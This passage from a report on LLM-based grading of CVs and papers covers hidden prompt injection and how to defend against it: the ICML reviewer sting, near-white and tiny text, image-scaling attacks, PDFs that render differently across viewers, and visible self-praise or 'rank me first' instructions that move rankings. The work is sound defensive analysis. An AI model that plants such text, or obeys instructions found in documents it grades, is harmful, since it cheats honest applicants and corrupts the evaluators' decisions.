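The ICML organisers drew each paper's two phrases from a list of 170,000, so the chance of choosing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one accidental match across all the reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it. This is much stronger evidence than a hidden-text detector provides, because the organisers designed the test and could calculate the chance of a coincidence in advance.

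The 795 matching reviews came from 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were reciprocal reviewers, who must review other papers in order to submit their own. The organisers rejected 497 of these reciprocal reviewers' submissions. They also deleted the matching reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews matched. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. Most machine-learning papers have several authors, so many co-authors who had no part in a matching review probably lost a submission because of it.

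The marks caught only some violations. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that the test flagged about 1.5 per cent of some 53,000 reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM. The figures are not directly comparable, because one counts reviews and the other respondents, but the gap is large. The marks mainly catch people who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the review form.

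Detectors that look for the style of AI writing might catch more, but they put innocent people at greater risk. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five such detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified reviews as LLM-written when a human had written them and an LLM had only polished them. Even a low false-alarm rate would have led to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

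The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used hidden marks later in the year, and some reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover: "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the marks a poor mechanism that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

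Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from an AI without any effort. The argmin blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* called the ICML exercise a sting operation and predicted that reviewers would check for marks the following year. The ICML organisers had conceded that the marks are easy to circumvent.

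The ICML reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and the hidden marks produced reliable evidence against those who broke the agreement. But hidden marks can also make honest authors look guilty. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, and doing so revealed the hidden NeurIPS instruction. He believed the authors had written it and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag only after he found an instruction in a second paper and read a discussion on Reddit.

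Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and in the organisers' version of her own paper. Anyone who examined that version could have accused her of a violation she did not commit. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it was replying to reviewers who reported the instructions and telling them not to penalise the papers. Those replies do not protect an author whose reviewer notices the text and marks the paper down without contacting the organisers.

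A conference that uses such marks therefore has to run any hidden-text detector on the author's original upload and keep that file as evidence. If reviewers receive only page images, canonicalisation removes the organisers' hidden instructions along with any that the authors added.

### Sanctions and fair handling

ICML may punish a hidden prompt by rejecting all the authors' submissions, which can harm people who had no part in hiding it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, therefore urge group leaders to be vigilant about the papers they submit. If a doctoral student hid a prompt in a paper co-authored by a supervisor with ten other submissions, the chairs could reject all ten, including papers by students who had never met the offender. ICML may also name rule-breakers to other conferences and journals that ask.

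Collective punishment gives senior authors a reason to supervise their groups and prevents them from shifting blame to a junior colleague. But it is harder to justify for hidden text than for most misconduct, because a co-author who carefully proofreads the PDF will not see the hidden line.

ICLR has a different rule. It treats a hidden prompt as collusion if the prompt leads to a positive LLM-written review, so the organisers would need evidence about the review as well as the paper. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm's advice to employers, describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for using white text to instruct the court's AI not to challenge their petition.

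A fair procedure starts with evidence the applicant can examine, and a suspicion score is not enough. HCD and PhantomLint both identify the passage that caused the flag, so an employer can show the applicant the rendered page beside the extracted text, with the hidden words marked. The employer also needs to keep the original file, because a cleaned copy no longer contains the hidden text. Mintz advises employers to keep records in case an applicant challenges the decision.

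A person then has to look at the evidence and consider innocent explanations, such as a template, a watermark or an OCR mistake. In the hireEZ validation, this kind of check overturned the flags on 40 of the 100 files that only HCD had flagged. Mintz calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard, and Kingery reports that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. It helps if someone other than the grader examines the flag, since an unproven suspicion could otherwise affect the grade.

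The applicant also needs a chance to reply before any penalty. They might be able to produce the template that contained the hidden words, or show that a CV-writing service prepared the file. The collusion rules in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook offer a model. Under them, the organisers notify the accused and consider their response before making a final decision. ICML's rules provide for investigating suspected misconduct but do not mention a right to reply.

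Conferences have tight deadlines, and the NeurIPS handbook says the chairs' decision is final because time is short. Canonicalisation eases this pressure because the organisers can grade the visible page like any other submission while they wait for the author's answer.

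## Can software decide what a human reader would have seen?

A rule to grade only the visible page is ambiguous, because "visible" can mean three things. Text is drawn if it changes at least one pixel of the page image, perceptible if a person who looked closely could read it, and noticeable if a typical hurried reader would spot it. White text on a white page is not drawn. Nearly white text is drawn but not perceptible, and a pale line of small print at the foot of page 60 may be perceptible but not noticeable.

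Canonicalisation can show only whether text is drawn, because the same-page guarantee no longer applies once a single pixel differs. Real applicants already use text that is drawn but hard to see. Zhang and colleagues reproduce six cases from the hireEZ CVs, most of which use white text on a white background or low-contrast text that a reader would have trouble noticing.

### Text too faint for people but not for OCR

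While building PhantomLint, Murray found that the OCR program Tesseract could read text in the colour #fefefe on a white background. A person sees only a blank page, because the red, green and blue values of #fefefe are each 254 on a scale from 0 to 255, and those of white are each 255.

If OCR reads an invisible word, PhantomLint wrongly counts it as visible. The same mistake does more harm in page transcription, because the transcript then contains the word as plain text, just like the rest of the CV.

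Murray addresses this by blurring the low-contrast regions of the image before running OCR. Blurring mixes pale letters into their background until Tesseract can no longer read them, and PhantomLint then reports them as hidden. A canonicaliser could use the same step to keep faint text out of its transcript. But the software has to decide which regions are low-contrast, and legitimate documents contain pale text too.

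### Where should the cut-off be?

Web designers measure contrast with a formula set out in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.6:Contrast (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*, part of the accessibility guidance of the World Wide Web Consortium:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05).

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. For all but the darkest greys, a grey with the value v in each channel has the luminance

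L = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

For #fefefe, v is 254 and L is about 0.991, so its contrast with white is 1.05/1.041, or about 1.01:1. Black on white has a contrast of 21:1.

The light grey #999999 has a v of 153 and an L of about 0.319, which gives a contrast of 2.85:1. This grey is common in designs that aren't meant to hide text. According to Disability World's *Contrast ratio*, designers often use it, or something lighter, for placeholder text in web forms. A CV template could easily use it for dates.

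W3C's accessibility guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5:1 for text of ordinary size. A canonicaliser that deleted all text below this ratio would delete some that most people can read, such as grey dates. W3C started from older standards, which recommend at least 3:1 for readers with normal vision, and multiplied by 1.5 because people with 20/40 eyesight, typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by roughly that factor. The minimum is therefore what a reader with moderately poor sight needs, and it is far above the point where text disappears. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* exempts text that is "not visible to anyone", but the contrast ratios do not identify such text.

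Honest authors also often miss the minimum contrast. Website Spec's *Colour contrast* calls low contrast the most common failure that automated accessibility checks find on the web.

A much lower cut-off would spare the grey dates and still remove #fefefe. The hireEZ rule for text close to its background colour sets such a cut-off, equivalent to a contrast of only about 1.08:1 for grey on white. However, legibility depends on more than colour. W3C notes that large, thick letters are easier to read at low contrast, and that software may draw a thin font much fainter than its specified colour. W3C still tells web authors to measure the specified colours, because they do not control how a visitor's software smooths the letters. The operator of a canonicaliser controls the renderer, so they can measure the pixels it produced.

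Even with better measurement, a canonicaliser needs a cut-off. If a line of white text on a white page is darkened one step of grey at a time, it becomes black after 255 steps, and no reader could tell any of these pages from the one before it. A canonicaliser that gave the same output for any two pages that look the same would have to give all 256 pages the same output, so it could not remove the white line without also removing the black one. Every usable system therefore treats some pair of nearly identical pages differently, and an applicant who learns where the cut-off is can make text just visible enough to pass it.

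The operator can at least choose a cut-off that does little harm. For example, the software could replace every pixel that is almost the background colour with the background colour. Pages that differ only in such pixels then become identical, so the same-page guarantee covers them too. This works on plain paper but is harder for text on top of photographs or shaded banners, which have no single background colour to compare with.

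### Faint text in screenshots

Vision-language models can read faint text too, so image-only grading has the same problem. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib, two engineers at the browser company Brave, described an attack on Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's users can ask the assistant about a screenshot of a web page. In the demonstration, the page included instructions so faint that a user would hardly see them, and the assistant carried them out. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet ran OCR on the screenshot but could not confirm it because the browser's code is not public.

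How faint text must be before a model stops acting on it depends on the model. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) placed commands in images and counted how often they made a model use a tool. At the highest contrast, the commands succeeded in 47 per cent of trials against both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the text almost matched its background, the rate fell to zero for both but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small type had a similar effect. Text 8 pixels high succeeded in 7 per cent of trials against Claude and 5 per cent against GPT-5.5, while Gemini's rate stayed at 65 per cent or more at every fixed size. An operator who sets a cut-off by testing one model would have to test again after switching to another.

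A model that obeys no hidden commands may still have read them. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that models could often transcribe a command in a page image, and recognise it as a command, without carrying it out. This reduces the risk from instruction injection, but a faint list of invented skills only has to be read to affect a grade. Tests that count obeyed commands therefore probably understate the risk from data injection.

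Models can also miss text that people see. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested images with two overlapping layers of text. People can read both layers, for instance by squinting or stepping back, but the models read only one. Such images are presumably rare in CVs, though a watermark or stamp across a certificate is similar. A cut-off based on what the model can read would therefore not match what people can see in either direction.

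### Images that change when software resizes them

Many AI services shrink large images before the model receives them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that an image can look harmless at full size but display readable instructions once shrunk. The technique worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, and on Genspark, another company's AI assistant.

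Software that shrinks an image computes each new pixel from several old ones, usually giving some of the old pixels more weight than others. Fine detail that a person overlooks at full size can therefore combine into a shape that was not apparent before. The effect is related to the false ripples that appear in photographs of striped shirts, except that here an attacker plans the pattern.

Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image but sent the model a smaller version. Even a user who inspected the image carefully would have approved a different image from the one the model received. The same could happen with a photograph in a CV or a figure in a paper if a reader inspects the page before the provider's service shrinks it for the model.

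An operator therefore has to set the resolution before anyone inspects the page. The renderer produces each page at its final size, within the provider's limits, so the service does not need to shrink it. The person and the model both receive that image. Trail of Bits similarly recommends limiting upload dimensions instead of resizing images, and showing users a preview of what the model receives if resizing is necessary.

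The renderer also resizes pictures to fit the page, so a figure can still look different to someone who opens the original file and zooms in. But anything that appears during resizing is in the final image, where a reviewer can find it.

A very low resolution would erase tiny text completely, but it would also reduce accuracy. At the coarsest setting that Liu, Xu and colleagues tried, Qwen's score on clean documents fell from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100.

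### Which program draws the page?

A PDF has no official rendering, although "the page" has so far meant a single picture. Thienpreecha and Subramanian write that PDF interpretation "is not canonical", and Galois' *Room for Disagreement* counts about 60 viewers on platforms in active use. The developers of these viewers and the editors of the PDF standard keep correcting inconsistencies.

Kuchta, Lutellier and colleagues (2018), in *On the correctness of electronic documents*, measured how often PDF viewers disagree. They took a random sample of 2,313 PDFs from US government websites, opened the first page of each in eight viewers and compared the results by eye. At least one viewer drew the page differently for 314 files (13.5 per cent), though nobody had designed the files to deceive. The average document had 28 pages, so checking every page would probably have found more differences. The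 viewers dated from 2016 or earlier, and current ones may agree more often.

More than half of the 314 files involved a font that the PDF named but did not include. Some viewers substituted another font and others left the text out. One viewer, MuPDF, failed to draw certain images, so scanned documents appeared as blank pages. If a grader's software had this fault, an applicant who submitted a scanned certificate would get no credit for it.

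Kuchta and colleagues had no correct version to compare with, so they accepted whatever at least five of the eight viewers drew. In 56 of the 314 files, no more than four viewers agreed, so there was no majority. To automate the comparison, they also needed a way to separate differences a person would notice from those a person would not. Comparing the images pixel by pixel raised many false alarms, because viewers smooth the edges of letters in slightly different ways. The researchers switched to a similarity measure modelled on human vision, but had to choose its threshold by experiment.

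Even simple drawings can affect the text around them. *Anecdotal Survey of Variations in Path Stroking among Real-world Implementations* (2020) includes four test curves in its own PDF. Adobe Acrobat and Firefox drew them correctly, but in Foxit and SumatraPDF they spilled over the text above.

An author can also deliberately make a PDF display differently in different viewers. *Fickle PDFs*, by the web security company PortSwigger, presents an invoice with a total of £399 in Apple's Safari and Preview and £999 in Chrome and Firefox. Nothing in either version looks faint or out of place. In a CV, the same trick could show a recruiter one degree class and the grader another.

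Liu and Ming defined hidden content strictly in their tests, keeping a document only if its planted claim did not appear on the page in any of the ten programs they used to display it. That rule is sensible for an experiment but poor for a grader, because it would count text as visible even if it appeared in only one obscure viewer.

### Reconstructing the page from the rules

For Office files, Li defines the human view relative to a particular application's default view, such as Word's print layout. Li objects to relying on one renderer because that only replaces the extractor's interpretation of the file with the renderer's. Li's defence, Prism, works out as much of the human view as possible from the file format's published rules.

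Those rules determine whether a passage marked as hidden appears, how a number looks in its cell and which footer belongs to a page. Prism computes these results in about half a millisecond per document. It deletes white text only if the page behind it is also white. In a test with 28 new manipulated files, it recovered what a human reader would have seen every time, and three current models given its output answered every question correctly.

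The rules do not determine where a floating text box ends up. Li gives the example of a paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating box. If the application places the box between "is" and "valid", the sentence means the opposite. Prism passes such cases to a slower process that takes about 12 seconds per document. This process renders the file with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, has a vision-language model read the two pictures, and compares the results. If the results differ, Prism flags the passage as ambiguous instead of choosing a version. The two programs agreed on 25 of 26 slide layouts, and the exception had two text boxes directly on top of each other.

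Flagging is the right response when the human view is ambiguous, and a majority vote like the one Kuchta and colleagues used would hide the ambiguity. Li points out that agreement between two programs is not proof, because they may share an error. Prism also leaves open the question of faint and tiny text. A line of half-point type got past its rules, and Li had not yet tested whether the slower process would catch such text.

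### Showing reviewers what the grader receives

An operator who grades job applications can give human reviewers exactly the canonical form that the grader receives, an option that Li's setting does not offer. Differences between viewers then no longer matter. Resizing does not matter either, provided that reviewers can open the image at full size, since a browser may shrink a page to fit the window.

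This makes the input the same for both, but people and models still differ in their ability to see faint text. A reviewer who receives a page image with #fefefe text sees a blank space where the grader may detect a sentence. Page transcription has an advantage here because its canonical form is the transcript, in which the faint sentence appears in ordinary type. A reviewer who reads the transcript beside the page can spot words that aren't visible on the page, much as the British recruiter Louis Taylor found hidden words by turning a CV's text black. Image-only grading produces no transcript. The operator could display a second copy of the page with exaggerated contrast, but that copy would show what is on the page, which may differ from what the model read.

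All of this depends on somebody looking at the submissions, and organisations use LLM graders largely because they have too many to read. A recruiter may open only the CVs at the top of the ranking. Hidden text that lifts one applicant onto the shortlist may push another off, and nobody opens the second applicant's file to find out why. Li considers the risk greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the one who acts on the model's output, and gives CV screening as an example.

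A reviewer who looks at a document may still miss text that is visible on the page. Murray observes that tiny text can appear as a short straight line, which is easy to overlook. People skim long appendices, while a model receives every word. Almost nobody reads an acrostic, which one detector ranked worse than chance, even though it is in full view. Software cannot settle what a reader would have noticed, because one recruiter may notice a line that another, reading at a different time, misses.

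However, software can direct a reviewer's attention. A canonicaliser has access to the size and contrast of each passage it rendered, so it could highlight the faintest and smallest ones instead of silently deleting or keeping them. The pale dates on an honest CV would then take a reviewer a few seconds to check and would not count against the applicant. Highlighting would not help with a sentence in ordinary black type in the middle of a long paragraph, because its appearance doesn't distinguish it from the surrounding text.

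## What does canonicalisation cost honest applicants?

Canonicalisation can harm an honest applicant by deleting something the grader needs or by misreading something on the page. Text cleaning is more likely to delete too much. Page transcription and image-only grading mainly risk misreading, because they replace the file's exact characters with a model's reading of a picture.

### Legitimate invisible text

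A scanned certificate is a picture of a page. W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* calls scanned documents inherently inaccessible because they contain no characters for a screen reader to read aloud to blind people. The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* explains that OCR software therefore often places invisible text over the scan, so that people can select the words or listen to them. A text cleaner that deletes everything invisible would remove all the text from an honest applicant's scan, and the applicant would get no credit for the certificate. Page transcription avoids this because it runs its own OCR on the picture.

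Ordinary conversion software does not always remove hidden text. OCRmyPDF adds OCR text to PDFs, and the *Advanced features* page of its manual describes several modes for pages that already contain text. The "skip" mode copies the page unchanged, along with anything hidden on it. The "redo" mode strips invisible text but cannot recognise text that was drawn and then painted over. Only the "force" mode turns every page into a picture before running OCR. It also adds a new invisible text layer, so an operator who ran a hidden-text detector afterwards would find invisible text in honest files too.

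PDFs can also contain alternative text, a description of an image that a screen reader reads aloud. According to W3C's *Applying text alternatives to images with the Alt entry in PDF documents*, the description should include any important words in the image. A grader that sees the page loses little if this text is removed, but one that receives only an OCR transcript may lose both a chart and the author's description of it.

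Discarding ActualText can undo an applicant's corrections. The PDF Association lists fixing OCR errors as one use of ActualText, so an applicant might use it to correct a misread surname in a scanned diploma. A canonicaliser that runs OCR again discards the correction and may repeat the mistake. But using ActualText unchecked is unsafe, because a cheating applicant can falsify it.

OCRmyPDF's "redo" and "force" modes also discard the tags that mark headings, tables and reading order for screen readers. This affects a blind reviewer or applicant who has to check the converted file, though not a model that reads page images. The operator can keep the original for blind readers, but they may then hear hidden text that the grader never received.

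### When normalisation changes the meaning

NFKC, the Unicode procedure that turns 10² into 102, also damages fractions. It changes "1¼ years of experience" to "11/4 years of experience", which reads as more than twice as long. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

The Unicode Consortium recommends a milder form, NFC, for general text and considers NFKC more suitable for restricted uses such as identifiers. NFC merges only sequences that should look identical. For example, a file can store Ç as one character or as a C followed by a cedilla, and NFC converts both to the same form. This helps an applicant whose name a search might otherwise miss, and it leaves 10² unchanged. An operator can therefore search an NFKC copy for suspicious phrases and give the grader the NFC version.

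NFC does not solve the problem for most PDFs, where a raised 2 is usually an ordinary 2 in a smaller size and a higher position. Plain extraction turns 10² into 102 even without normalisation. OCR can keep the exponent if it recognises the position, but the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model for converting documents, lists superscripts and subscripts among the features that have traditionally been difficult for such models.

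Other cleaning steps can damage non-English names and words. If software replaced every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter, the Russian name Анна would become a mixture of two alphabets, and a search for the correct spelling would fail. Barach's system deletes all format characters, which would misspell many Persian words that use an invisible format character to stop neighbouring letters from joining. A cleaner therefore needs different rules for different scripts.

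### How accurate is OCR in 2026?

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models, released up to September 2026, on 1,475 artificial pages such as invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page had a clean version, one with simulated damage, and one that someone had photographed or shared as a compressed screenshot. The overall score, out of 100, averages the results for text, formulas and tables. The best model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 79.7 across the three versions, and the average model scored 63.8.

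The clean pages are the closest match to a CV that the operator renders from a PDF, and the best model on them, TeleOCR, scored 87.2. Models scored an average of 11.6 points lower on the photographed and shared pages. An applicant who photographs a certificate because they have no scanner would face that loss with any LLM grader, since the photograph has no embedded text to extract.

A score of 87 does not mean that 13 per cent of the characters are wrong. The text score is

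100 × (1 − d / m),

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's output into the correct text, and m is the length of the longer of the two. Text in the wrong place can therefore cost many points even if every word is right, while a serious mistake can cost almost nothing. On one clean page, a model called GLM-OCR read USD 426,370.00 as USD 420,370.00. On a page of 3,000 characters, that single substitution would leave a text score of 99.97, but in a grant budget it would remove $6,000. The original page also gave the amount in words, which the model read correctly. A grader that noticed the contradiction might blame the applicant.

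Other models misread 11 per cent growth as 112 per cent, turned a subscript into a division, and left out a table cell containing an amount. The choice of model also depends on the layout of the submissions, as these averages over all three versions of the pages show.

| Part of the page | Best score | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 74.3 |
| Formulas | 77.8 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 77.4 |
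| Tables | 87.3 (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 87.3 |
| Reading order | 75.1 (TeleOCR) | 60.4 |

GLM-5.3-Flash leads overall partly because the overall score leaves out reading order. An employer who chose it for its overall score could get poor results on two-column CVs. Each row uses its own measure, so these scores do not show that tables are easier to read than plain text. On real documents, *MORE* (2026), a benchmark covering 149 languages, found that tables were the main weakness. One model, dots.ocr, scored 94 for text and 40 for tables. An academic transcript is mostly a table, so a model with a good text score may still separate marks from their courses.

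Handwriting is harder to assess because the 58-model comparison covered little of it, and *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included handwritten notes in its 17-language benchmark but gave no separate score for them. Canonicalisation adds little risk here, because any LLM grader has to read a handwritten exam answer from a picture anyway.

### Who bears the errors?

OCR errors affect some applicants more than others. In *MORE*, the strongest model in the comparison by script, HunyuanOCR, scored 95.5 on Latin script, 91.5 on Cyrillic, 84.7 on Arabic and 71.9 on a group labelled "Sanskrit", which includes Lao. All of *MORE*'s authors work for Tencent, which leads HunyuanOCR's development, but the other models also did much worse on the "Sanskrit" group than on Latin script. The results for any single language are uncertain because the benchmark has only about eight pages per language.

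Li, Lin and colleagues found that scores were 14.0 per cent lower on average for languages with non-Latin scripts. In Hindi, models often dropped the marks that indicate vowels, and one output changed the name Arvind to Aravid. In Russian, they replaced Cyrillic letters with Latin ones that look identical, so a person proofreading the transcript could not see the error. Some models read two-column Arabic pages from left to right, so the second column came first.

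The evidence on accented Latin letters is more reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on isolated blocks of text, measured by edit distance, was 2.6 per cent for French, 4.1 per cent for English and 5.0 per cent for Vietnamese, so accents alone do not seem to cause many mistakes. But the benchmark did not score names separately, and a name gives a model less context for guessing an unclear letter than an ordinary sentence does. A misspelt surname might not change a grade, but it could stop an employer from matching a CV to a reference or a degree record.

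The same-page guarantee protects only applicants whose pages are identical. It does not correct this unfairness, because these errors affect equally qualified applicants whose pages differ. An average error rate can hide the difference, so an operator has to measure errors separately by script and layout.

### What a grader loses by reading images

A grader that reads page images can misread them too, but it produces no transcript to check. Researchers therefore compare its answers from the images with its answers from the same document as text. Liu, Xu and colleagues did this for the six models in their injection experiment, using English documents from standard question-answering tests. They scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. For each of the 191 documents, they also wrote a question that required the model to combine two passages. The table shows each model's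 score from images as a percentage of its score from text.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions combining two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.4 | 89.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 101.6 | 102.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.8 | 100.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 99.5 | 101.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.3 | 96.9 |

On ordinary questions, the models kept 93 to 102 per cent of their performance. Qwen was almost unaffected on these, but its score fell from 59.2 to 36.7 on questions that combined passages. An employer who tested it only by asking for an applicant's latest job title would have missed this weakness. The other models' scores show that this loss comes from the choice of model and is not inherent in page images.

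The documents in this experiment were text that the researchers had rendered themselves, so the results say less about crowded CVs or photographed certificates.

Performance on tasks that depend on exact characters can fall even when general comprehension does not. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues gave three models the output of their software tools as images. On simulated customer-service tasks, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On programming tasks, it fell by 9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.4 mini, but did not fall for Kimi K2.6. One wrong character can invalidate an edit to a program, or a registration number or web address in a CV. The researchers warn that a misread identifier can lead to a confident wrong answer instead of a visible failure. Computer code is better submitted as a plain-text file, which needs no OCR.

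### Forms, templates and previews

An operator can reduce these errors by changing how people apply. The benchmarks above did not test such changes, so the argument for them is based on how they work.

A web form with plain-text boxes avoids OCR. It gives applicants no control over fonts, colours or layers, and the website can show them exactly the text that the grader will receive. Software still has to deal with pasted invisible characters. Applicants have to retype their CV for each employer, which takes time. Plain text also cannot hold figures or complex equations, and applicants still have to upload certificates. A form suits job history and short answers much better than scientific papers or design portfolios.

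A PDF form does not offer the same protection, because it is still a file with its own fonts and hidden data. If the operator converts it to an image, any answer too long for its box may be cut off.

If the operator requires a fixed template, applicants have to reformat their documents but not retype them. The operator can specify one column, large type and simple tables, then test the OCR program on sample pages whose correct text is known. This reduces layout errors and still allows figures and equations. It does not help when the OCR program reads the applicant's writing system poorly, and applicants can still add white text, so the operator has to convert the file anyway. A template also penalises people who cannot easily use the required software.

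A preview lets applicants keep their own layout. The website converts the file and asks the applicant to check the transcript before submitting. Liu and Ming note that people who upload a PDF do not usually see the extracted text, so at present an honest applicant may never learn that a model received the wrong degree class. The applicant knows the correct facts and has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

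Proofreading a two-page CV takes a few minutes, but a long grant proposal could take hours, and a wrong digit is easy to miss. The PDF Association says, in the context of accessibility, that whoever runs OCR must make sure the result is correct. By that standard, the operator must test the OCR program even if applicants approve its output.

Previews also create security problems. If applicants can edit the transcript freely, they can add claims that are not on the page. The operator could instead let them only upload a clearer page, or show a human reviewer each edit beside the original. A preview shows a cheating applicant whether faint text survived the conversion. With unlimited attempts, they could adjust the text until it did. Limiting the number of uploads makes this harder but gives honest applicants fewer chances to fix errors.

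A preview is less useful for image-only grading, because the applicant would see a correct image but not how the model had read it. The operator could ask the model to list the name, dates and qualifications it found, and let the applicant confirm them. A blind applicant, who cannot check a page image, could also check this list if it were in accessible text.

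## What can still sway the grader when all remaining content is visible?

Hiding an insertion keeps people from seeing it but makes no difference to the model. Canonicalisation stops applicants from hiding insertions, but it doesn't remove those written on the page in ordinary type. It therefore deters this kind of cheating only where a person may look at the page.

Barach argues that applicants who put instructions to the screening system in their CVs face a "concealment dilemma", because hiding an instruction can expose it to the detector and leaving it visible incriminates the applicant. In the ResumeShield benchmark, the detector missed 4 of 72 manipulated CVs, and all four contained a reworded instruction in plain view. The detector still caught reworded instructions that were hidden, because it also searches for signs of concealment. A visible instruction incriminates the applicant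 only once a recruiter has read it.

A rough calculation shows how likely that has to be. Let q be the chance that a person notices the insertion, g the applicant's gain if nobody does, and c the cost to the applicant if somebody does. The insertion is worth trying if (1 − q)g > qc, or

q < g / (g + c).

If an applicant's loss from being caught, c, equals the gain from going undetected, a one-in-two chance of discovery removes the expected benefit. If c is nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance is enough. But unless the employer adds a penalty, c is close to zero for an applicant who expected a rejection anyway, and even a high chance of discovery does not deter them.

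The chance that a person will discover an inserted instruction depends on the grading process. In hiring, a successful instruction moves the CV to the top of the list, where a recruiter is most likely to read it. On a course where the model's mark is final, perhaps nobody reads the essay. Some insertions also look innocent to a human reader, because praise and confident claims are normal in an application.

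### One sentence of self-praise

Baxi and colleagues measured how much a single added sentence can change a CV's ranking. They gave a model an advertisement for an IT support job and ten synthetic CVs as plain text, and asked it to rank the candidates without ties. All ten had the required 5 years of experience. The researchers then added a sentence to one CV. One version described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the other was an instruction to rank the candidate first whatever the CV contained. Neither version added a qualification. The table shows the average number of places gained over 100 rounds and the share of rounds in which the CV rose.

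| Model | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places (86%) | 4.1 places (85%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6 places (7%) | 2.4 places (60%) |

When ten CVs are equally good, each one starts at position 5.5 on average, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to that limit. Praise alone put the CV at or near the top almost every time, and adding an instruction did not raise it further. GPT-4o mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the instruction.

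The researchers also tried a mixed pool, in which five candidates had 10 years of experience and five had 5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise moved a weaker candidate up 3.0 places on average, though the candidate rose in only 41 per cent of rounds. An order moved them up 6.5 places on average. If the model had otherwise ranked the five stronger candidates first, a weaker one would have started at position 8 on average, so this gain would have taken them past nearly all the stronger ones.

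The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost disappeared once about eight in ten CVs contained the sentence, because only one candidate can come first. An honest applicant would presumably still fall behind those who used it. A grader that marks each essay separately has no fixed number of top places, so competition would not limit the gains in the same way.

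The experiment used one job, two models and almost identical CVs. Real CVs differ in many ways and already contain plenty of self-praise, so one more sentence of it would probably stand out less. The result suggests a risk mainly in close decisions, where little else separates the candidates.

### Confident writing

An applicant can sway the grader just by rewording existing text. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in both a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately, and all six preferred the confident version more often than the cautious one. For 21.0 per cent of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version, while for 2.8 per cent it accepted only the cautious one. The figures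 for GPT-5.5 were 5.6 and 1.0 per cent.

Much of this difference seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. An author who already writes like most ICLR authors therefore has less to gain from sounding confident than the 21 per cent suggests. Some of the penalty may be fair, since a heavily hedged claim can be a weaker claim. An automatic factual-consistency check gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965, so the rewriting may have changed the meaning slightly.

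Other experiments also suggest that visible wording can sway a model's judgement. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, presented the same evidence of competence in differently worded and structured CVs, and found that open models' decisions were unstable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added flattery, appeals to authority and similar phrases to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The phrases raised scores by up to 8 per cent, and warning the model about them did not remove the effect. The 14 models tested are now old, but *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) adds a more general reason for concern. With the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted a model's judgement about as much as deliberate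 persuasion did.

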